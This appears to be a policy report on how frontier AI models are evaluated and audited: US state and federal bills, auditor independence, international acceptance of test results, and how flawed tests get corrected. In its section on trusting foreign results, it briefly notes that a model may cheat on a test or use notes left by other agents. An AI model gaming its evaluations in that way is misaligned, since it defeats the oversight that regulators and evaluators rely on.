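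California took a different route with SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The version of SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models against standards that those bodies wrote themselves. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Such certification comes closer to an adequacy audit, but it also gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because the defence would be the same whoever issued the certificate. The 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct, but it didn't specify what an audit must find out.

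### The federal proposal

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. They later split it into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) assigned all the checking to one licensed independent verification organisation, while the FRONTIER Act divides it between an ordinary auditor and a licensed verifier.

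| | June draft | FRONTIER Act: audit | FRONTIER Act: assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses the auditor | CAISI | Nobody | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
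| How often | Twice a year | Once a year | At least every six months |
| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The same, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking | The same, with only narrow limits, which the verifier must report |
| Compliance | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Adequacy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reproduction | If CAISI orders it | No | If the Under Secretary orders it |

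The assessment would change who specifies the tests, with verifiers proposing them and a federal official approving them. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a verifier's license submits a plan that lists the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary grants the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Since the benchmarks would be in the plan and not in a regulation, Commerce could probably let a verifier replace a saturated benchmark without the 15 months that an ordinary rule might take.

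It is less clear whether Commerce could set thresholds for everyone. The June draft allowed regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing catastrophic risk. The July bill tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which must cover how developers identify their thresholds, but it no longer mentions regulating the thresholds themselves. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide whether the power to set "minimum requirements" includes the power to set thresholds. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures that bring developers under the bill but could not lower them. If training became much more efficient, only Congress could extend the bill to cheaper models.

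A verifier that finds a framework inadequate recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it has done or intends to do. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow the recommendations, although later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In less urgent disputes, publicity would be the main pressure on the developer, which must publish a redacted copy of each assessment.

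In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the 11 bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Like the American AI Security Act, the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends. Its sponsors intend its ban on certain state duties to apply to the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, so it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

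### Regulatory markets

The federal design closely resembles one that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that detailed government rules suffer from a technical deficit, because officials know too little to turn public goals into workable requirements. Letting companies regulate themselves, they say, creates a democratic deficit, because nobody accountable to the public has decided how much risk is acceptable.

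In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws licences from those that fall short. This leaves decisions about risk to elected officials and measurement to specialists.

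The division works best when the government can measure the outcome. It could, for instance, limit self-driving cars to a certain number of injuries per million miles and drop a private regulator whose clients exceeded the limit. There is no such record for catastrophic AI risk, so a few years without a disaster among a verifier's clients would not show whether the verifier was careful or lucky.

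The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem with a verbal standard, which requires enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 2% chance each year of contributing to $100 billion of damage has an expected yearly loss of $2 billion. It passes if its developer counts $10 billion of yearly benefits, but fails if the verifier counts only the $1 billion that existing models could not also provide. Congress would leave the choice of which benefits to count to the Under Secretary and the verifiers. The design would reduce the technical deficit but, unless regulations specified how to count benefits, bring back part of the democratic one.

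Supporters think that detailed rules would be worse. Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues that the FRONTIER Act does not fix a single testing method in statute, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill weakens that accountability by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to attract any verifiers, since a small organisation could not insure itself against billions of dollars in damages, but it leaves licensing as the main way to hold them accountable.

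### When the audited company pays

The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other or making the fee depend on the result. Licensed verifiers would have to meet conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary writes. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may fear losing the next contract. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, losing one client would halve a verifier's income from assessments.

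A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects the accuracy of their reports. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published the study in 2013, randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had a technical agency recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks.

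Auditors may also sell other services to the clients they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. An AI verifier that also sold safety advice to the developers it checks would have a similar conflict of interest.

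### Too few qualified auditors

A verifier has to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is hard in so small a field. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract specialised work, such as biology tests, but the verifier remains responsible for the whole assessment. The Act also provides for the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

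The bill starts the assessment duty only after the Under Secretary has licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. Developers then have a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the licensing rules would be due in June 2027. If the first licence followed in December 2027, developers would have until December 2028. If no verifier qualified, the duty would never begin. The June draft set the deadline at one year after enactment whether or not any verifiers existed, which could have forced Commerce to license weak verifiers.

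The whole scheme in the June draft would also have expired after three years, and few people would build a verification business for a market that might close so soon. The sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no such expiry.

### Licences and assignment

Competition among verifiers can improve audits if customers or insurers prefer companies with strict verifiers, but verifiers have a reason to compete on leniency if developers mainly want quick approval. The threat of losing the licence is meant to prevent this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the verifier approved fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections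 that the developer ignored.

That exception, which the June draft lacked, rewards verifiers for warning early. It could also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations. A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence, because losing one of three verifiers would leave the other two with more work than they could do.

Government assignment goes further by removing the developer's choice of verifier. Commerce could draw a qualified verifier by lot for each developer, replace it every two years and pay it from fees collected from all developers. The bill doesn't do this, but it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If another verifier did that work, it would resemble the rechecks in Gujarat. Assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on, though Commerce could preserve some of it by giving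 more work to verifiers whose findings held up.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator embedded in the company can observe testing decisions that a visiting auditor would have to reconstruct. For example, staff might try four versions of a hacking test and report only the lowest score. That score could be accurate, and the auditor might never ask about the other three versions, but an evaluator who attended the meetings would probably know about them. An embedded evaluator can also examine a model that the company uses internally before any release. The evaluator standard AEF-1 could supply minimum terms for access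 and independence.

Working so closely together can also make evaluators less critical. In 2009 a confidential review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the Columbia professor David Beim, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw, some of whose staff they worked alongside every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, but limits this risk by normally keeping them at one site for no more than seven years. The Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, but the inspectors are federal employees, so a plant cannot choose or dismiss them. A company that makes a voluntary pledge can keep the power to choose and dismiss its evaluators, and can also withdraw the pledge.

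## Can one country's test result count in another?

An auditor licensed in Washington has no official standing in Brussels or Seoul, although developers sell the same models in all three places. If ten governments each tested a model for 30 days before release, one after another, the developer would wait 300 days. Governments can cooperate to different degrees to reduce this duplication.

To share a compute threshold, governments only have to agree on a number and on which operations to count. A shared capability threshold, such as completing half of all tasks, means little unless they also use the same tasks.

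Governments can accept a shared test method, so that each can run the test itself with the same tasks, software and scoring rules. The software has to work on different systems, a property Paskov and colleagues call portability.

If one country accepts another's test result, nobody has to repeat the test. Acceptance requires a common test method, a reason to trust the people who ran the test, and a law that lets officials rely on testing done abroad.

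Governments can accept each other's test results without sharing a threshold. Two governments might agree that a model solved 60% of certain hacking tasks, while one imposes duties at 50% and the other at 70%. Chemical regulators have done something similar for more than four decades.

### How chemical regulators share data

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its system of Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains that governments must accept health and environmental safety data from another country if the laboratory followed two sets of rules. The *Test Guidelines* describe how to run each kind of test, such as how long to expose fish to a chemical and what to record. According to the OECD, the Principles of *Good Laboratory Practice* govern how the laboratory works, including the layout of testing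 areas, equipment calibration, animal handling and the archiving of results. Neither set of rules determines whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

The rules on laboratory practice matter because a laboratory can claim to follow a method and still invent the data. In the 1970s, American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many manufacturers, had fabricated results, and soon introduced compulsory laboratory rules. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, each country inspects its own laboratories. In 1989 the OECD set a framework for governments to recognise one another's inspections, and teams from other countries periodically check the inspectors.

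If a manufacturer tests a new pesticide on fish in an inspected laboratory in India, regulators in Germany and Japan have to accept the study, but only "for assessment purposes", in the words of the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. Each country still decides for itself whether farmers may use the pesticide. The EU, for instance, withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because it feared that levels in groundwater would exceed the EU limit for pesticides, while American farmers went on using it.

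The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system covers the 38 OECD members and seven other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Non-members have been able to join since 1997. The OECD estimates that all its work on chemicals saves more than €309 million a year. Some of its pages attribute this sum to MAD alone, but the report behind the estimate does not, so MAD's share is probably smaller.

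Repeating a chemical study takes more animals and sometimes months of laboratory work, whereas rerunning an AI test is fairly cheap. In the rough budget for a government institute, timing experts on new tasks costs about seven times as much as running the models, so sharing tasks would save most of the money. Accepting another country's results would mainly save AI regulators time, and fewer organisations would need access to an unreleased model without its safeguards.

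Regulators would also have to confirm that the model tested abroad was the same one they were regulating. Developers may update a model several times a year, whereas a chemical has a fixed structure. A foreign test report would have to identify the exact version tested, and regulators would need a rule on how much a developer may change the model before the result no longer counts.

### Few common thresholds

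*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules in force or proposed by 30 July 2026 in places without a frontier developer, such as the EU, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It therefore excludes the United States and China. The surveyed governments have a strong reason to use foreign test results, because they must regulate models built elsewhere.

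Only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself, and both use a compute threshold. South Korea's is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean category. Most other jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI rely on a written description of the model or on the kind of content it produces. Governments could negotiate a common compute threshold, but Schwab and colleagues point out that descriptions offer nothing comparable to align.

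The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation, only six of them in binding law. Its detailed findings list two that bind the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. But according to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, so the strength of the Korean provision is unclear. Most of the 136 provisions name a kind of test without a benchmark or a passing score. Only two mention *human uplift* testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, even though most weapons thresholds are defined in those terms.

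A foreign result has little legal use in a country with no threshold. If South Korea's institute found that a model solved 60% of its hacking tasks, officials in such a country could read the report, but the result would not trigger any legal duty. Schwab and colleagues also found that, of the 11 jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given that body power to act on its findings.

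Schwab and colleagues built their survey's categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete, and they left out defence and national security. They used a language model to extract many of the provisions, though researchers checked each one. Companies can also be under more pressure than the legal form of a provision suggests. A Japanese interviewee told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

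Companies might reuse one regime's tests in other countries without any agreement between governments. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views. One is that developers can sell an identical model everywhere but give the full safety documents only to European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so varying them by country would be expensive. Both could be true of test results. A developer that has tested a model for the AI Office could easily send the same report to officials in Nairobi, though nothing obliges it to.

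### Three joint tests

Governments have made more progress on methods, mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members adopted that name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator (DSIT, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Members have run three joint testing exercises.

In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called, tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on whether it invented facts missing from a text, and on several languages. They recorded their settings, such as limits on answer length, and compared how differences in method affected the results. The network reported that they also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore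 and Inspect from the UK. The US government reported that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which members presented in February 2025. It tested whether two open models followed safety rules in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The safeguards varied in strength between languages and between kinds of harm. The grading also varied in reliability, because AI and human graders did not always agree. Two institutes could therefore get different scores from identical answers if one used a model to grade them and the other used people.

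The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattack skills. The European AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise mainly aimed to find problems in how institutes test agents, so it did not rank the models or establish that one institute's score could replace another's. AISI's list of nine participants does not include the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise.

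The network drew on these lessons in the guidance it published in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends always grading every model's answers the same way, but allows the prompts and settings used to produce them to differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. This is sensible advice, but two institutes could both follow it and get different results, since each would look for the best prompts in its own way.

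The guidance also recommends that evaluators tune their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though NAAIMES notes that larger sets need a smaller share for tuning. With a 200-question test, the final score would rest on only 40 to 60 questions, and a result of 50% would be uncertain by about 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction. A legal trigger would need far more questions than many current benchmarks have.

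The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. A law on cyberattacks or biological weapons would depend on these. The network plans to cover agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Agreements and equivalence clauses

The British and American institutes have come closest to sharing results. Their governments signed a non-binding memorandum in April 2024, and later that year both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. On the American institute's hacking tasks, the model solved 32.5%, slightly less than the best earlier model in the comparison (35%). The British institute used different tasks, and the model solved 36% of those at a practitioner's level, more than the best earlier model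 (29%). If a legal duty had applied to any model better than its predecessors, whether it covered this one could have depended on which institute's result counted. The two institutes published their findings together, but neither dropped its own tests because the other had a result.

Some laws let compliance with one set of rules count under another, but they don't extend this to the tests that trigger legal duties. California's SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting serious AI incidents are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and meeting them satisfies the state's reporting duty. If it breaks them, it also breaks state law. The clause covers only incident reports and federal rules, so a test by the EU's AI Office could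 not count under it.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a testing body in another country to assess high-risk AI systems for the EU market if that country has an agreement with the Union and the body meets equivalent requirements. This arrangement could one day resemble MAD's recognition of laboratories, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Developers can already use the same test in the EU and California, because both let them choose their own tests. A company can put the same hacking benchmark in the safety framework it writes for each. Whether governments accept each other's test results will matter more if they begin to prescribe tests, since a developer could then face several incompatible ones.

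### Obstacles to trusting a foreign result

Under MAD, regulators receive the study itself and can check how the laboratory reached its conclusions. A foreign regulator cannot do this with the classified American review because its threshold and tasks are secret. The US government might share them with close allies, but an ally that relied on them could not explain its decision to the developer or a court.

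Commercial secrecy is easier to manage. Chemical companies also guard their data, and OECD governments adopted rules on protecting and exchanging it in the 1980s. An AI developer's contract with an evaluator would have to let the evaluator pass its report to other governments. This needs to be agreed in advance, because a developer may control what the evaluator can publish, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

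Elicitation is a harder problem, because an institute can follow every written rule and still be less skilled than another at drawing out a model's full capabilities. Institutes may also test different versions of a model. NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, for example because some hosts compress it to save computing power.

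Language matters most for tests of safeguards. A model that can write an attack program when prompted in English has that ability in every country. But if it refuses dangerous requests in English and answers them in Telugu, an English test of its refusals would mislead an Indian regulator.

Governments could accept some foreign results despite these problems. If a foreign institute saw a model take over a simulated company network, poor prompting would be no reason to doubt that the model can do so. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts or a larger token budget. A government could therefore apply its duties when a foreign test finds a dangerous ability, but run its own test before clearing a model that showed no such ability abroad. The developer would still need a way to contest the result, because the model may have cheated or, as in UK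 AISI's runs of July 2026, used notes left by other agents.

Results far from the threshold are also safer to accept, as with a developer's own practice tests. Suppose two institutes each write 100 tasks of equal difficulty and test a model whose true success rate is 50%. By chance alone, their scores would differ by more than 14 points about once in 20 comparisons. Joint exercises could measure how much differences in elicitation add to this margin.

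### Rivalry and the US–China channel

MAD includes countries that compete in the chemicals trade, but rivalry over AI also concerns military power. NAAIMES has never included China. The American centre describes its work in the network partly as a way to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST. China also tests for different things. Under its national standard for generative AI services, a provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The risks it covers include content that breaches the state's "core socialist values", and a pass would give an American regulator almost no information about hacking.

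At the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments nevertheless set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from each government's text closely match, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", and neither mentions testing.

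Testing came up later, in a US statement. On 10 November, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Exchanging best practices would not require the two countries to accept a common test method, still less each other's results.

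The incident channel needs a trigger too. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An incident threshold may be easier to agree on than a capability threshold, because an incident such as a break-in at a hospital leaves evidence that both governments can examine without seeing each other's tests.

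## How should the work be divided so that errors can be corrected?

A second test, at home or abroad, may show that the first one was wrong. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A new model solves 47, so its developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Two months later, researchers give the same model better tools and ten times as many tokens, and it solves 68. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. The developer may have tested honestly and still underestimated the model.

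The word "solves" is ambiguous. If the rule covers any model that can solve half of the tasks, the second result shows that the developer needed the stronger safeguards from the start. If it covers only models that solved half of them in the official test, 47 remains the legal result, and the researchers have shown only that the official test was too weak.

### The same error under five arrangements

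If a legislature wrote the tasks, the threshold and the token limit into a statute, anyone could repeat the test and see how much the token limit affected the result. But the developer would have done what the statute required, so there would be no decision to reopen. Researchers who objected to the limit would have to persuade lawmakers to change it.

A regulator that publishes its own suite of tasks has more options for correcting errors. It can retest the model, and if its rules let a later result replace an earlier one, the developer might have stronger safeguards in place within weeks. Raising the token limit for all models would take longer, because that could require a new rule in the United States. The published tasks may also end up in the next model's training data.

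If the suite were classified, the researchers would have to use their own tasks and would not know the threshold. They could send their findings to the agency but might never learn whether it acted. The agency could retest the model at once and change the suite within weeks. If it saw no reason to retest, the error could last until someone used the model in an attack.

A standard would mostly govern how to run the test. If a harmonised standard allowed the smaller token budget, the developer would keep its presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would have to show that the developer had broken its duties anyway. Under the EU's rules on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference in the Official Journal. This removes the presumption sooner than a committee could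 write a new edition, but it leaves companies without an agreed method in the meantime.

A developer that wrote its own test could rerun it in days, but it has the least reason to look for a higher score. Under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the score of 68 alone would not give an attorney general grounds to sue a company that had honestly reported 47, because the company would have broken no promise.

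| Who writes the test | Who would notice | Who could reopen the decision, and where | How soon the test could change | Who answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, in a statute | Anyone who repeats the test | Nobody, if the developer followed the statute | Often more than a year | Elected members |
| Regulator, with open tasks | The regulator, researchers, rival companies | The regulator, in its own proceedings, and then a court | About 5 to 15 months in the US | The head of the agency, through the legislature |
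| Agency, with classified tasks | Mainly the agency | The agency, in private | Weeks | Officials, to a few legislators with access to secrets |
| Standards body | Evaluators who use the method | A regulator or court, which must overcome the presumption | Years, though the Commission can withdraw the reference sooner | The Commission, for accepting the text |
| Developer | Its own staff, or outsiders after release | The developer, internally; an attorney general only over a broken promise or false statement | Days or weeks | Nobody in public office |

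The classified suite and the developer's own test can be changed fastest, but outsiders would also find mistakes in them hardest to spot. Being able to change a test quickly therefore helps only if the people who control it look for errors themselves.

A test can also trigger duties wrongly. Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 tasks, but 20 of those 55 were in its training data and it solves only 35 (44%) of the other 80. Its developer would notice quickly, since it pays for the extra safeguards and knows what data it used. If a statute set the test, the developer would have to wait for an amendment. If a regulator had published the tasks, the developer could show it which ones had leaked. A classified suite is less likely to leak, but a developer that suspected some other fault could not examine the tasks. In the EU, a company that thought a standard unsuitable could use another method and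 defend it. A developer with its own test could replace the tasks, as long as it published its reasons.

### Who can challenge a result

Most legal remedies help when a model is wrongly covered, because the company harmed by the decision can use them. In the EU, the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 169*. A provider generally has two months to sue and starts in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. On complex technical questions, EU judges mostly look for manifest errors, unfair procedure and missing reasons. They can annul a classification but cannot substitute their own. They have more power over fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine on appeal.

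A provider's right to request a reassessment is much narrower. In the European Commission's edition of Article 52, only providers whose models the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria have this right. A provider whose model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and whose arguments for an exception failed, would have to go to court instead. Even an eligible provider cannot insist on a new assessment, because the Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess the model.

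The Commission can also reverse decisions that favoured a provider. It reads the Act as requiring a provider that has won an exception to notify the Commission again if it learns that the exception rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or that the facts behind it will change substantially. If the developer in the example had won an exception with its score of 47, it would probably have to report the score of 68. Procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 also let it reopen closed penalty proceedings if it had relied on wrong information or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

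These rules also limit how well a provider can check the case against it. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may then read unredacted documents under terms of confidentiality, but its own engineers normally may not. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. To find a flaw in a test, the provider may therefore have to rely on outside experts who know its model less well than its staff do.

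In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a person harmed by a final agency action ask a court to set it aside. An action is final once the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A developer wrongly required to delay a model under a Commerce rule would have been harmed by a final action.

Someone who thinks the agency has missed a dangerous model has much weaker rights. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Anyone may petition an agency to write or amend a rule, and a court can usually review a refusal, but the process can take years. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court did not rule against it until 2007.

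Executive Order 14409 offers both sides less, because section 5(c), as printed in the Federal Register, creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. The clause does not cancel statutory or constitutional rights. But a company suing under the Administrative Procedure Act would first have to show that a designation in a voluntary scheme has legal consequences, which would be difficult. The order also provides no appeal within the government.

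### Who should write which test

Who writes a test largely determines how easily others can find its mistakes. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four approaches. A public institute can write a test itself or jointly with contractors. Independent organisations can write one, paid by a public institute or by companies. An AI company can also write its own tests, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

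Officials can choose who writes the test in two steps. The first is to find out who is able to write it, which depends on knowledge of the danger and of testing methods, access to the model and to classified information, and money. The second is to choose among the capable candidates based on who would be fastest and whose independence matches the seriousness of the danger. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, officials should ask whether they could detect a test that did not work, and how long that would take.

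Correcting errors depends most on whether officials can check that a test measures the danger it is meant to measure. An official can check a company's hacking test by watching whether the model gets into the network. Checking whether a set of biology questions measures help with a weapon is much harder, because nobody can build the weapon to find out.

Thurnherr and colleagues discuss writing tests but not who should set the threshold. They acknowledge that writing a test, running it and interpreting its results are hard to separate, because an evaluator may need to know how a test was built to understand its results. They suggest requiring companies to report on the tests they develop and to register some internal tests before running them. In the invented case, a registered plan would show whether the developer chose the small token budget in advance or after seeing a higher score with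 a larger one.

### How specific the rules should be

Once legislators know who should write a test, they still have to decide how much of it to put into law. The law can set a specific rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, or a principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should begin with principles for most frontier AI safety duties and move towards rules as they learn more.

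Schuett and colleagues argue that a detailed rule is likely to require the wrong thing when either the danger or the action that would reduce it is poorly understood. They also consider how much legal certainty companies need, how far companies' interests differ from the public's, who has the necessary expertise, and how often the requirement will need to change. They conclude that statutes, regulations and even voluntary standards should leave methods of model evaluation fairly general for now, because elicitation is "more art than science" and companies know best how to get strong results from their own models. Reporting duties can already be specific, since it is fairly clear what information a government needs.

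They pair these principles with close supervision, including independent evaluators and possibly officials based in developers' offices, and they want governments to build up expertise urgently. As methods settle, the principles should become rules. But American nuclear regulators moved in the other direction. They began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents such as Three Mile Island.

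The two invented errors show that principles make it easier to catch a missed danger, while rules make it easier for a harmless company to prove that it has no duty. Under a principle of adequate elicitation, a regulator could tell the first developer that its token budget was too small, without amending anything. The developer would reasonably object that nobody had told it how much was enough. A rule fixing the budget would have given it certainty but protected the mistaken 47.

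The case for principles depends on several assumptions. One is that regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate even if they could not write a detailed rule. That seems likely for an institute such as UK AISI, which has tested dozens of models, and less likely for an office with a few dozen staff. Another is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues, who list these assumptions, concede that this one could support either principles or rules. Companies may interpret a principle in their own favour, but they may also follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests.

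### Cyber, biological and general tests

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies pay several outside organisations to write tests of cyber misuse, and perhaps require companies to write tests that officials can verify. Many experts work outside government, most of the necessary information isn't classified, and testers can do much of the work with ordinary access to a model. Testing a model without its refusals requires more access, so companies would have to open their systems or do that part themselves. A regulator could already write specific rules on what counts as a successful attack and what records to keep. It should be less specific about how to elicit a model's abilities, because UK AISI found that models' performance was still improving at the largest token budget it tried.

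Who should write a biological test depends on how sensitive its questions are. For a test of detailed instructions for advanced weapons, with strong elicitation and deep access to the model, Thurnherr and colleagues favour public institutes, which can use government experts and classified information. For a study of whether unclassified help from a model makes a weapon easier to build, they favour funding several outside groups. By the criteria in *From Principles to Rules*, the threshold is poorly suited to a rigid rule, because little evidence connects any particular score with real harm. Rules about who may see the questions and how they must store them are much easier to write.

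*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* gives no example of a general-capability test, but its criteria are easy to apply to one. The questions contain no dangerous secrets, most of the tests need only ordinary access, and anyone can repeat a public benchmark, so officials could accept a developer's result and check it easily. These tests are also the most suitable for a specific rule, because an entry trigger affects more companies than an escalation trigger, and those companies need to know in advance whether they are covered. The regulator should write that rule, since benchmarks can saturate before a legislature replaces them.

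### A combined design

These arguments support dividing the work on a single test among several bodies. The statute would name the danger, such as serious help with attacks on power grids and hospitals, and use training compute as a first filter. The regulator would publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret. A standard would govern access, records and reporting. The developer would run the tests, and an outside evaluator chosen by the regulator would repeat a sample of them.

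Two of these parts conflict, because a developer that runs secret tasks on its own servers can read them. The regulator could use each task for only one model, but this would be expensive. In the rough budget for a government institute, testing ten models a year in four fields, with 100 tasks per test, would require 4,000 new tasks a year, and timing experts on them would cost about $48 million instead of $4.8 million. It would be cheaper to give the developer practice tasks that match the secret ones in kind and difficulty, and keep the secret ones for the outside evaluator.

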